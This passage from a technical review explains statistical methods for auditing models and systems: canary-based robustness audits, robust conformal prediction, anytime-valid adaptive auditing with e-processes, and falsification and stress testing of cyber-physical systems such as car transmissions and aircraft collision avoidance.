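Cebere and colleagues found no violations in several other libraries, including JAX Privacy and PipelineDP. They stopped at the first fault in each program they audited and used small test datasets, for example 200 records with two columns. They could easily have missed a fault that occurs only with unusual data or in one run out of 10,000. Most of the faults they did find came from ordinary programming around the noise steps rather than from the mathematics, which is good evidence that a correct proof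 is not enough.

### Canaries for adversarial robustness

Adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. For an image classifier, a common test lets an attacker change the brightness of each pixel by up to 8 of 255 levels, which people hardly notice. Developers can report the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under a particular attack. They can also give a certified radius for an image, a guarantee that no change smaller than the radius will alter the model's answer.

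Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, adapted the privacy auditors' canaries to look for the samples on which such claims are weakest:

1. Train a reference model, and use it to find training images for which a small change would do most to close the gap between the correct label and the runner-up.
2. Give 1% of the training images, chosen in this way, the runner-up's label instead of their own.
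3. Train the model again with its usual defence against attacks, and keep the canaries for which it has learned the wrong label.
4. Search for a permitted change that makes the model return to the correct label.

They tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with three defences that train the model to withstand attacks:

| Defence | Success of ordinary attacks | Canaries learned with the wrong label | Share of these restored |
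|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 36.8% | 67.4% | 91.1% |
| MART | 35.5% | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 38.7% | 98.0% | 64.3% |

With the Madry defence, changes of at most 4 levels per pixel were enough to restore 61% of the learned canaries.

Jung and Szyller conclude that ordinary tests miss serious weaknesses, but they compare attacks that do different tasks. The ordinary attack pushes a correctly labelled image towards a wrong class, while the canary attack returns a mislabelled image to the class it resembles, which is probably easier. Counting all canaries also shrinks the differences between the defences, since the attack restored 61%, 71% and 63% of the full sets. The study shows that a model can have much weaker spots than its average suggests, but it does not estimate how many ordinary images are as easy to attack as the canaries.

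The results also depended on how hard the auditors searched. When they twice moved the TRADES canaries closer to the boundary between the two labels and retrained the model, the share restored rose from 64% to 74%. The model's accuracy on ordinary images stayed similar.

The certified defences held. With randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority answer, the average certified radius was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries. No attack succeeded inside a certified radius, so the audit refuted no certificate. It found images for which the certificates promise very little. (Attacks on the certificates themselves, through errors in the tools that issue them, are a separate matter.)

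### Prediction sets under attack

A conformal guarantee can also fail when test cases are altered, because the margin q comes from unaltered calibration cases and the altered test cases are not exchangeable with them. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) reports that changes too small to see can drastically reduce coverage.

The firm's intervals of plus or minus 4 kilonewtons illustrate the effect. Suppose a supplier can misstate a hook's dimensions by amounts too small for the firm to notice, and each misstatement moves the prediction up to 1 kilonewton further from the true load. The interval now contains the true load only if the original error was at most 3 kilonewtons. With the bell curves from the earlier example, overall coverage falls quickly:

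| Largest shift of the prediction | Lowest overall coverage |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| 1 kilonewton | 87% |
| 2 kilonewtons | 69% |
| 3 kilonewtons | 39% |

An actual attack may do less damage than this, because the supplier might not know which way to push each prediction. Measuring coverage under one attack therefore shows only that the worst case is at least that bad. To find out how bad it can get, a tester needs a limit on how far any attack can move the prediction.

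Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, get this limit from the design of the network. They build it so that its outputs can't change by more than a known constant L times the change in the input. An input change of size r then raises the score of the true answer by at most L × r. If a case has score s, it is certain to stay covered as long as

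r ≤ (q − s)/L.

The tester calculates this safe distance for each case in a fresh set of labelled data. The share of cases with a safe distance of at least r, minus an allowance for chance, is a lower limit on coverage under any attack of size r. The same distances work for every r, so the tester need not guess the attacker's strength in advance.

Massena and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, with 3,000 images for calibration and 5,000 for this evaluation. They required the limits to hold for all sizes of change at once with 99.99% confidence. If 90% of the 5,000 images have a safe distance of at least r, the guaranteed coverage is about 87.5%, a modest reduction for a limit that covers every possible attack.

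A user who wants to keep the nominal coverage under attack can enlarge the prediction sets instead. The enlarged set contains every label that the ordinary set would contain for some input within distance r of the altered one. The original input is one of these, so if its set contained the true label, the enlarged set does too. In *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) find these labels with programs that calculate limits on a network's output.

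The sets can become too large to be useful. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Massena and colleagues' sets averaged 111 labels and had 97.4% coverage at a nominal level of 90%. The best competing method returned all 1,000 labels every time. Yet the permitted change was only 0.02, measured as the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one colour in one pixel by 5 of 255 levels almost reaches this limit. The method also covers only changes measured this way, and it works best with networks built for the purpose.

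Another option, which takes less computation, is to calibrate on attacked cases. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) shows that coverage rises with the strength of the attack used in calibration. When the target is 90%, a suitable strength can keep coverage between 87% and 93% over a range of later attacks. But the experiments used a simple single-step attack for both calibration and testing. A better attack of the same size could push coverage below that range, so this protection, like a privacy audit, depends on the quality of the attack used.

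*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) uses a different method for programs that detect attacks on computer networks. The attacker's permitted changes don't alter the description of the traffic used to compute the score, so they can't reduce coverage, but changes the designer didn't anticipate still can.

Even guarantees designed to hold under attack have contained mistakes. The first robust conformal method averaged scores over noisy copies of each input, but its proof ignored the error from using a limited number of copies. According to Jeary and colleagues, the method did well in experiments, but other researchers later found its formal guarantee invalid. The corrected version often returned every possible label. Massena and colleagues found a second mistake in the same work, in a theorem about the coverage of ordinary prediction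 sets under attack. The proof treated a number calculated from the calibration data as though it had been fixed beforehand, and a later paper repeated the error.

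## Searching adaptively for failures while keeping the statistics valid

Tramèr and colleagues were able to train about 28,000 models to choose their attack, and then test it on new ones. An auditor who has to pay for each case would rather use every result to decide what to test next, and stop as soon as the answer is clear. For example, if a hook breaks outside its interval at −30 °C, the auditor tests another cold hook next. Developers often test applications built on language models in this way, with only 10 to 50 cases. Testing adaptively saves work, but ordinary statistical methods then give wrong answers.

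### Peeking and choosing

An ordinary significance test limits false alarms to 5% only if the tester fixes the number of cases in advance. If the tester checks repeatedly and stops at the first significant result, every check adds another chance of a false alarm. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, simulated trials of a reading app that had no effect. When testers checked after every 10 pupils per group, up to 1,000, and stopped at the first significant result, 37.6% of trials gave a false alarm, compared with 5.1% when they tested only once, at the end.

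If researchers keep checking a standard significance test as data arrive and never stop, a false alarm is practically certain. The statistician Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

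Choosing cases based on earlier results also makes their average misleading. If 40 of the auditor's 50 hooks are cold because the first cold ones failed, the share of misses is a poor estimate of the rate across production as a whole. As with other uneven samples, the auditor can correct for this if the selection probabilities are known. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, predict a new model's answers from the records of earlier models, then adjust the predicted average after each real answer, giving more weight to questions that were unlikely to be selected. Their interval for the average stays valid after every question, even if the predictions are poor. However, wrong predictions and very uneven selection probabilities slow the method down, and choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better than their adaptive rules.

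Adaptive choice helps more when the auditor wants one specific comparison. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, estimated how much better a hate-speech classifier ranked comments about one social group than comments about another. To get within 0.02 of the true gap, they needed 144 queries on average, compared with 5,956 for stratified random sampling. But they had to name the groups beforehand and have correct labels for all the comments, which an auditor looking for an unknown failure can't do.

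### The model's null and the auditor's null

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, give up on the average and test for the existence of a failing group. The auditor first sets a threshold q, the lowest acceptable performance, and a minimum group size ε, as a share of all cases. At each step, the auditor picks a group of at least that size, draws a case from it at random and scores the model's answer. The results bear on two null hypotheses, which are claims that a test tries to refute:

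- The model's null: every group with at least a share ε of the cases performs at q or better.
- The auditor's null: by case m at the latest, the search will have settled on groups that perform below q, and it will stay with such groups.

Refuting the model's null shows that a failing group exists, while refuting the auditor's null shows only that the model passed this particular audit. Both nulls are false when a failing group exists but the search misses it. They can't both be true, because a search can't settle on failing groups if there are none.

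### Testing by betting

To test the null hypothesis that the model's error guarantee holds, the auditor bets imaginary money against it. If the guarantee holds, the odds are fair and no betting strategy can be expected to make money, so large winnings are evidence that the guarantee is false.

Suppose the firm claims 95% coverage in every group above the minimum size, and the auditor suspects that coverage in some group is only 80%. The best bet against 95%, if coverage is really 80%, multiplies the auditor's money by the ratio of the two probabilities of whatever happens:

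- after a miss, by 0.20/0.05 = 4;
- after a hit, by 0.80/0.95 = 0.842.

The auditor starts with 1 unit of money, bets all the money on each case, and rejects the claim once the total reaches 20 units. If coverage is exactly 95%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1, so the bet is fair. If coverage is higher, the auditor loses money on average.

| Results so far | Calculation | Evidence against 95% |
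|---|---|---|
| 3 misses in 8 cases | 4³ × 0.842⁵ | 27 |
| 3 misses in 10 cases | 4³ × 0.842⁷ | 19 |
| 4 misses in 20 cases | 4⁴ × 0.842¹⁶ | 16 |
| 1 miss in 20 cases | 4 × 0.842¹⁹ | 0.15 |

Three misses in ten cases push the evidence past 20 unless the third miss is the tenth case, in which case it falls just short. The auditor can then keep testing, and another miss would raise the evidence to 77.

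This running total is an e-process, a measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping point if the claim is true. The threshold of 20 comes from Ville's inequality (1939): if the claim is true, the probability that the evidence ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Suppose the auditor always stops on reaching 20. If that happened more than 5% of the time, the auditor's average final wealth would be more than 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is the starting amount, and a fair game can't have an average gain.

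Ville's inequality by itself covers only the decision of when to stop, as *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) points out. The auditor can also change the experiment, because each bet is fair given everything that came before it. After six warm hooks, the auditor can switch to cold ones or bet on a different failure rate, as long as they place each bet before seeing its result.

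Auditors can also combine independent audits of the same claim by multiplying their evidence. In an example from *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026), one laboratory has evidence of 7.3 and another has 8.7. Neither reaches the 20 needed to reject the claim, but their product, 63.5, does.

### The price of flexibility

An auditor who had fixed the number of hooks at ten in advance could have rejected the claim after three misses, since the probability of three or more is only 1.2% if coverage is 95%. With the e-process, three misses may not be enough to reject it. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* also simulated a reading app with a modest real effect. By 200 pupils per group, the e-process had detected the effect in 21% of trials, whereas an ordinary test planned for that number detected it in 52%. But in trials without an effect, the e-process gave false alarms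 only about 2% of the time, however often the analysts looked. That is below the permitted 5%, partly because Ville's inequality also limits false alarms when monitoring never ends.

The auditor's choice of bet also affects whether the test detects a false claim, and how quickly. If coverage in the chosen group is really 80%, the bet in the example typically takes a little over 20 cases to reach the threshold. With 40% coverage, as for the firm's cold hooks, it takes about five. But if coverage is 90%, the evidence tends to shrink, even though the claim is false. A bet on 90% would work then, but would need about 145 cases. Zhou and colleagues therefore let the auditor update the suspected failure rate after each case.

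A slow search also weakens the evidence, because the auditor loses money on groups that perform well. After 20 hits in a row, the evidence in the example is down to 0.03 and would have to grow about 600-fold to reach 20. To limit this loss, the auditor can divide the initial stake among many imaginary bettors who start at different cases. Those who start after the search has found a failing group have lost nothing on the earlier groups. The total money held by all the bettors is still valid evidence, because their initial stakes add up to 1.

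### What a pass means

From case m on, the auditor can also bet that the chosen groups perform well, which is a bet against the auditor's null. For the firm's 95% claim, the auditor might bet on 99% coverage. Each hit then multiplies the money by 1.042 and each miss by 0.2. The model passes after 73 hits if there are no misses, and each miss adds about 39 to the hits required. If coverage is exactly 95% everywhere, the model has at most a 5% chance of failing the audit and at most a 5% chance of passing it, so the audit will probably end without a verdict.

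An auditor can declare a failure at any time but can't reliably declare a pass before case m. Zhou and colleagues prove this by contradiction:

1. Suppose m is 40, and a test has more than a 5% chance of correctly passing a model at case 30.
2. Imagine a second search that chooses the same groups for the first 30 cases and only failing groups from then on. The auditor's null is true for this search, so a valid test may pass the model at most 5% of the time.
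3. The first 30 results have the same probabilities in both searches, so the test has to pass the model equally often in both. The 5% limit therefore applies to the first search too.

A pass does not by itself prove that the model is reliable in general. Zhou and colleagues show that this conclusion requires an asymptotically consistent search, meaning that if any failing group exists, the groups the search chooses will eventually perform below q. With such a search, the two nulls become exact opposites as m grows without limit, and refuting the auditor's null then shows that no failing group exists. This is because a search can settle on failing groups only if one exists, and a consistent search will, by definition, settle on such groups if one does.

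The theorem depends almost entirely on this condition. Some searches satisfy it, such as random sampling combined with a learning method known to converge on the true accuracy for each kind of input. But the theorem concerns a limit that no audit reaches. A consistent search might need 5,000 cases to find a failing group, and with m set at 40, the model could pass long before that. A pass is therefore evidence only about the failures that this search would probably have found in the cases it used. An auditor could estimate which failures those are by planting known ones and counting how many the search finds, much as privacy auditors plant canaries. Zhou and colleagues leave measuring an auditor's quality to future work.

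### Science questions and clinical notes

Zhou and colleagues first tried the method on GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. They simulated a model by giving each combination of subject and level a probability of a correct answer, which let them decide where the failures were. The accuracy threshold was 85%. In the worst version, accuracy in chemistry was 25–40%, and in the mildest it was 60–77%. In a fourth version, no group was below the threshold. They ran each audit 100 times, with up to 250 questions each time.

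Their adaptive auditor had no access to the questions' subjects. After every answer, it retrained several small neural networks to predict accuracy from a question's text, and it mostly chose questions with low predicted accuracy. Of the four kinds of e-process they tried with this auditor, the one that combined an adjustable bet with staggered starts detected failures most often. An ideal auditor that was given the failing group from the start needed only 15 to 25 cases.

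Auditors with fixed plans, such as sampling all known subgroups equally, did much worse and often passed the degraded models. These passes were technically correct, since the searches had not settled on a failing group, but anyone who took them to mean the models were reliable would have been wrong.

No auditor reported a failure in the version that had none. By the rule of three, 100 runs without a false alarm put the false-alarm rate below 3%, which is consistent with the guarantee. But avoiding false alarms was easy here, because accuracy in chemistry was 92–96%, well above the threshold. Detecting the failure was also fairly easy, because chemistry makes up 42% of the questions and even a random choice lands on it almost half the time. The results show that adaptive betting can detect a failure with many fewer cases when the failing group is large, but they are weak evidence about rare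 failures.

The other audit used real errors. A language model and human experts had each extracted information about patients' social circumstances from 81 clinical notes, in 28 categories such as housing and substance use, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The model agreed with the experts in 88% of them, but agreement ranged from 58% for identifying high-priority patients to 100% for the date of last substance use. With the threshold at 83%, agreement was too low in 11 of the 28 categories.

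A random sample would probably not have revealed this, since overall agreement was above the threshold. The adaptive auditor again had access only to the text, but it learned to concentrate on the weak categories. The correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor chose it was −0.84. In 40 repetitions with up to 400 comparisons each, the same e-process as before detected the failure more often and with fewer cases than any alternative except an auditor that knew the weak categories in advance.

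### Where the guarantee can break down

Failures count only in groups that meet the minimum size. Zhou and colleagues set it at 5%, which would exclude the firm's cold hooks, at 2% of production. Adding enough ordinary hooks to reach 5% would give a group with about 74% coverage, so the claim would still be false, but a milder problem in the cold could go undetected in such a mixture. Each category in the clinical notes is also below the minimum, with 3.6% of the comparisons. A 5% group that included all of the weakest category, which has 58% agreement, would still fail, because its agreement would be only about 70% even if every added comparison were correct.

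The model's null is far stricter than it looks because "every group" includes contrived ones, as it does in the coverage guarantees that Barber and colleagues studied. Suppose the clinical model always gives the same answer to the same input. Its wrong answers then form a group with 12% of the comparisons and an accuracy of zero. To satisfy the null, the model could be wrong in at most 0.85% of all comparisons, which is 17% of the smallest permitted group. Nobody can bet on a group of wrong answers without knowing beforehand which answers are wrong, so a rejection still shows that the failures are partly predictable. But the procedure can reject the null without identifying the failing group, and a rejection is much more useful if the auditor can also describe that group.

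The method also requires a random draw from the chosen group. Suppose coverage is 95% for all hooks below −20 °C, but the auditor picks one with a visible crack, and coverage for cracked hooks is only 50%. The average multiplier is then 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.842 ≈ 2.4 instead of 1, so the evidence tends to grow even though the claim about the group is true. An auditor who is keen to find failures can easily make this mistake. In the GPQA simulation, according to its detailed description, the auditor usually takes the question with the lowest predicted accuracy instead of a random one from the lowest 5%. The check for false alarms could not have exposed this problem, because every question in the version without failures had an accuracy of at least 85%.

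Sometimes there are no cases to draw from, for example because the application is new. The auditor then has to write test cases or generate them with a language model, as Zhou and colleagues did in a second version of the GPQA audit. A failure detected on generated cases is real, but those cases may come from a group that hardly ever occurs in use, so the failure may affect fewer cases than the minimum size implies. A pass applies only to the mix of cases that the generator produces.

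Finally, the auditor has to score each answer correctly. If 20% of the hits in a group are wrongly recorded as misses, a model with 95% coverage there appears to have 76%, and an auditor using the bet in the example would typically reject the claim after about 15 cases. Adaptive search makes this worse because it moves towards regions where the labels and the model disagree, even if the labels are wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that on eight widely used tests, at least three quarters of the models' apparent errors were errors in the test. The low agreement on high-priority patients may also be partly due to the experts, since the category calls for judgement. An auditor can have a second expert check every miss before it counts. This guards against false rejection but makes the test too easy to pass, because failures wrongly recorded as hits still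 count as hits.

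## Falsification of cyber-physical systems

A cyber-physical system, such as a gearbox or an autopilot, uses software to control physical equipment. Falsification is the search for a counterexample to a requirement on such a system, usually by optimisation in a simulator. Engineers can measure how close each simulated run came to failing and use that number to decide what to try next, whereas the auditors in the previous section mostly learned only whether each answer was right or wrong.

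### A score for every run

A common benchmark simulates a car with an automatic transmission. The tester controls the throttle and the brake, and one requirement is that the car's speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds. Engineers write this in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how measurements may change over time:

□[0,20] (v < 120).

Here v is the speed, the square means "always", and the brackets give the time interval in seconds. A diamond instead of the square would mean "at some point".

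For any run, the requirement is either true or false. The robustness score also gives the margin:

ρ = min (120 − v(t)), for t from 0 to 20.

If the car's top speed is 97, the score is 23. If it is 124, the score is −4, and a negative score means the run violated the requirement. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) gives the standard rules for scoring longer requirements. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" changes the sign. "Always" takes the lowest score over the period, and "at some point" takes the highest.

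The search is then a loop:

1. Describe the input with a few numbers, such as the throttle and brake positions in each five-second interval.
2. Simulate a run with those numbers and calculate its score.
3. If the score is below zero, stop and report the input as a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, choose new numbers that seem likely to lower the score, and go back to step 2.

Because the requirement is a hard bound, the tester can choose the numbers in any way.

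### Choosing the next input

Random search draws each input independently, without using the score. The alternatives differ in what information they use from earlier runs, and the yearly ARCH-COMP competition compares many of them. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the eight tools that took part.

Ψ-TaLiRo can use Bayesian optimisation to choose inputs where the score may be low. This suits slow simulators but works less well as the number of input values grows.

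Other tools learn how the system itself behaves. ARIsTEO, designed for simulations that take hours, fits a fast approximation called a surrogate model, searches it for failures, and checks each one on the original. FlexiFal uses a decision tree to predict the score and looks for branches where the prediction is negative. An earlier version trained a neural network instead. Kundu, Gon and Ray point out in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) that this lets people testing physical machines use the many existing attacks on neural networks.

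CRLFal uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. It sets the throttle and brake step by step during the run and gets a reward whenever the car's behaviour contributes to a violation. The newest approach, GLLMPro, uses a language model (GPT-5) to suggest promising inputs. The prompt contains the requirement, a description of the system's inputs and outputs, and the scores of earlier runs.

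Tools that rely on the score run into trouble when a requirement combines signals on different scales. One requirement for the car is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the speed stays below 35 for the first 4 seconds. To violate it, the car has to go faster than 35 while the engine stays below 3,000. The score is the larger of two numbers:

ρ = max (highest engine speed − 3,000, 35 − highest car speed in the first 4 seconds).

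If the engine reaches 4,000 and the car reaches 30, the score is max(1,000, 5) = 1,000. Raising the car's speed from 30 to 34 is a necessary improvement, but it leaves the score at 1,000. The optimiser will therefore slow the engine down first, which probably slows the car too.

ForeSee avoids comparing the two numbers. It works on one part of the formula at a time and learns which parts are worth pursuing. With inputs in the same format, it needed 108 simulations on average to violate this requirement, while random search needed 157. On a combination of three such requirements, it needed 163, slightly more than random search.

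Some scores do not guide the search for a violation. In *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report*, Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2021) note that a statement such as "the car is in second gear" is either true or false. For requirements about gears, some tools therefore score it as plus or minus one, and others as plus or minus infinity.

### Two requirements in ARCH-COMP 2026

Each team ran its tool ten times per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per run. The table compares the car's speed limit with a second requirement, that the engine stays below 4,750 revolutions per minute for 10 seconds. All these results use the competition's fixed input format. Each cell gives the number of successful runs and the average number of simulations in those runs.

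| Method | Engine below 4,750 | Speed below 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 10 runs, 18.8 | 0 runs |
| ARIsTEO (surrogate) | 10 runs, 22.2 | 0 runs |
| ATheNA (score plus an engineer's hints) | 10 runs, 83.4 | 0 runs |
| Ψ-TaLiRo (Bayesian optimisation) | 10 runs, 13.7 | 5 runs, 1,131.7 |
| ForeSee (one part of the formula at a time) | 7 runs, 52.4 | 8 runs, 472.6 |
| CRLFal (reinforcement learning) | 10 runs, 20.7 | 10 runs, 30.7 |
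| GLLMPro (language model) | 10 runs, 1 | 10 runs, 1 |

The engine limit is so easy to break that guidance hardly matters. When teams could choose the shape of the input themselves, random search needed 7.6 simulations on average. Random search never broke the speed limit in 15,000 simulations, so by the rule of three, fewer than about 0.02% of random inputs break it. But reinforcement learning broke it in every run, with about 30 simulations, and the language model broke it at the first attempt each time.

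This is probably because a car has to accelerate hard for many seconds to reach 120, and random inputs keep braking. Suppose reaching 120 requires a throttle above 80% and a brake below 10% of its range in four consecutive intervals. Only about one in six million random inputs satisfies that, since (0.2 × 0.1)⁴ is 0.00000016. But a driver joining a motorway may do exactly this. The failure rate for uniformly random inputs can therefore be a poor guide to the failure rate on the road.

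GLLMPro's prompts kept the original signal names, so the language model could use general knowledge about cars. The benchmark has also been public for about a decade, so it may have been in the model's training data. On a requirement about fourth gear, where common knowledge probably helps less, GLLMPro needed 161 simulations on average, while random search needed 48.

Knowledge of the system does not help every tool. ATheNA's developers had studied the car model and set the tool to favour a high throttle and a low brake, but it never found an input that made the car break the speed limit. Some other differences in the table are less informative than they look. Ψ-TaLiRo, for example, had one budget of 1,500 simulations for all the car's requirements, while other tools had 1,500 for each. Khandait and colleagues conclude that no tool has a clear advantage and decline to name a winner.

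A search that finds no failure is weak evidence of safety, even when several good tools get the same result. The competition includes a steam condenser whose pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a simulation. Ernst and colleagues report that in 2021, when allowed to choose the shape of the input, three tools each broke this requirement in at least 48 of 50 runs, with at most 300 simulations per run. In 2026, no tool that tried to break it succeeded, with up to 1,500 simulations per run. Breach, one of the tools that succeeded in 2021, had used pulses with variable timing. A tool that only tries other input shapes may never come near the failure, however many simulations it runs.

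### Counterexamples that did not hold up

A claimed counterexample is easy to check, since anyone can run the same input again. The organisers began doing this in 2021, and in 2026 they could not confirm some of the violations:

- FalCAuN reads its signals only at set times and ignores what happens in between. It reported violations of a requirement that a gap between two cars regularly becomes large enough and stays so for five seconds. A tool that misses the moments when the gap is large enough will report violations that did not occur.
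- ARIsTEO broke a requirement for a fuel controller with a throttle angle just below the permitted limit of 61.2 degrees. The file format rounded the angle to exactly 61.2, which made the input invalid. In this case, Khandait and colleagues found that both the tool and the validator were right.
- The validator also did not confirm violations that ARIsTEO and ATheNA reported for a magnet under the control of a neural network. The organisers plan to investigate such discrepancies, which may include bugs in the validator.

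The validator does not yet support the aircraft model or a set of synthetic models, so nobody has checked the claims about those independently.

The problems in 2021 were similar but larger. For one requirement on engine and car speed, FalCAuN reported violations in 49 of 50 runs, and the validator confirmed none of them. Another team had copied a formula wrongly. The validator had a wrong time limit, taken from one of the tools, and at first rejected correct results from the others. Updating the simulation software also changed some scores, though only around the tenth decimal place.

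Because of such numerical differences, Ernst and colleagues accepted a tool's claimed violation as confirmed even if the score was slightly positive. For the speed limit of 120, the tolerance was 1.2, so a run with a top speed of 119 could count as a confirmed violation. This tolerance is reasonable for comparing tools, but not for refuting a hard bound.

### From counterexamples to failure rates

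A counterexample proves that failures exist but not how common they are. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, try to answer both questions with one search:

1. Simulate some inputs from the whole input space, fit a Gaussian process to their scores, and add inputs where the score may be low.
2. If the model's lower limit on the score is above zero everywhere in the region, label the region safe. If the upper limit is below zero everywhere, label it failing.
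3. Otherwise, cut the region in half and repeat the process in each part.
4. Keep testing the labelled regions occasionally, and remove a label if new results contradict it.
5. Stop when the budget runs out or every region has a label or is too small to cut.

The result is a map of the input space, with an estimate of the share of inputs that fail. The guarantee limits, with a stated probability, the volume that the map labels wrongly, so a region labeled safe can still contain a small failing pocket. The failing share is the probability that a uniformly random input fails. Pedrielli and colleagues write that users can interpret it as the probability that a failing input exists, but that is wrong, because a failing input certainly exists even if only one input in a million fails.

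The guarantee also assumes that the score is smooth within each region and that the settings of the Gaussian process are known. In practice, the program estimates these settings from the data, and it uses the Gaussian kernel, which can make the predicted uncertainty between tests far too small.

Pedrielli and colleagues tested Part-X on a simplified model of an F-16 fighter with a system that prevents it from hitting the ground. The search varied the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw. They ran Part-X and random search 50 times each, with 5,000 simulations per run.

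| Starting altitude (feet) | Part-X runs with a crash | Random runs with a crash | Part-X's upper limit on failing inputs, per million | Lowest altitude Part-X reached (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | 50 | 702 | −38.5 |
| 2,338 | 35 | 15 | 12 | −0.45 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | 9.3 | −0.04 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0 | 8.8 | 0.06 |
| 2,350 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 11.6 |

From 2,338.4 feet, all 250,000 random simulations were safe, but Part-X found some crashes. From 2,338.5 feet, Part-X found none, but the upper limit hardly changed. The small change is sensible because the lowest run cleared the ground by less than an inch.

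The ARCH-COMP results are less reassuring. Part-X was the only method to supply probabilities there, and Khandait and colleagues publish its 95% intervals without analysing them. Random search offers a simple check. If it needs n simulations on average to find a violation, about one input in n fails. For four requirements on the car, with the fixed input format, the comparison looks like this:

| Requirement | Failing share implied by random search | Part-X's 95% interval |
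|---|---|---|
| Engine below 4,750 for 10 seconds | 5.3% | 11.6% to 27.7% |
| Second gear, once engaged, stays engaged for 2.5 seconds | 1.3% | 0% to 0% |
| Fourth gear, once engaged, stays engaged for 2.5 seconds | 2.1% | 0% to 7.7% |
| Speed below 35 for 4 seconds if the engine stays below 3,000 | 0.6% | 5.8% to 19.4% |

Each figure from random search is based on ten violations and could be wrong by a factor of about two, which is not enough to explain the differences. Three of the four intervals appear to miss the true share. The interval for second gear is plainly wrong, because Part-X itself found violations in all ten runs. The cause could be a reporting error, or it could be the method's assumptions, since a score for gears is not smooth and 2,000 simulations are few for an input with many dimensions. Part-X did well as a search method, finding a violation of the speed limit of 120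 in every run with about 30 simulations, but its intervals need checking before anyone relies on them.

### The most likely failure

A uniform distribution over inputs is rarely realistic, and finding the lowest score is not always most useful. In a driving simulator, another car can always swerve into the test car's lane too late for any software to prevent a collision. A designer learns more from failures that are likely to happen. Adaptive stress testing searches for these using a probability model of everything in the environment that can vary, such as wind or other people's behaviour.

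If x₁, x₂ and so on are the random events at each step, the probability of a whole run is the product of their probabilities:

P(run) = p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_T).

The logarithm of this product is the sum of log p(x) over all steps, so a reinforcement learner can maximise the probability by collecting log p(x) as a reward at each step. The learner also gets a large reward if the run ends in a failure, and otherwise a penalty based on how far the run was from one.

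*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied this to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Two aircraft had a near collision if they came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. In a separate study of almost six million random encounters, a later version of ACAS X had near collisions in about 1.7 out of 10,000. The 18% is the share of starting positions from which the search managed to cause a near collision, so it does not measure risk. Where the search found none, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether one was possible.

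Many of the failures involved the delay before pilots respond. In one, the first pilot was told to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before that pilot reacted, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. With three aircraft, the search found cases where all three received conflicting messages about who should climb, and all followed the same instruction. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

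Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, did not. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28. The reverse search, for encounters in which only TCAS failed, found 39. The difference agrees with the random simulations, in which ACAS X was safer, but it is weak evidence by itself because the counts depend on how well each search worked.

The probabilities are only as accurate as the model, which assumed noiseless sensors and pilots who always obeyed the first instruction after exactly five seconds and later ones after three. The model also left out the early warnings that make pilots aware of nearby traffic, so Lee and colleagues think sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft are even rarer in reality than in the model.

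### Importance sampling

A tester who wants a failure rate rather than examples can make failures more common in the simulator and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from a distribution q that favours failures, instead of the realistic distribution p, and gives each failing run a weight of p(x)/q(x). The estimated failure rate is

(1/n) × Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the failing runs.

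Suppose an aircraft loses control whenever an upward gust exceeds four standard deviations, and gusts follow a bell curve. The failure rate is then 32 in a million. If the tester instead draws gusts from a bell curve centred on four standard deviations, half the runs fail, and a failure at exactly four counts as 0.00034 of a failure. With 1,000 runs, the standard error is about 7% of the true rate. Ordinary simulation would need about seven million runs for the same precision.

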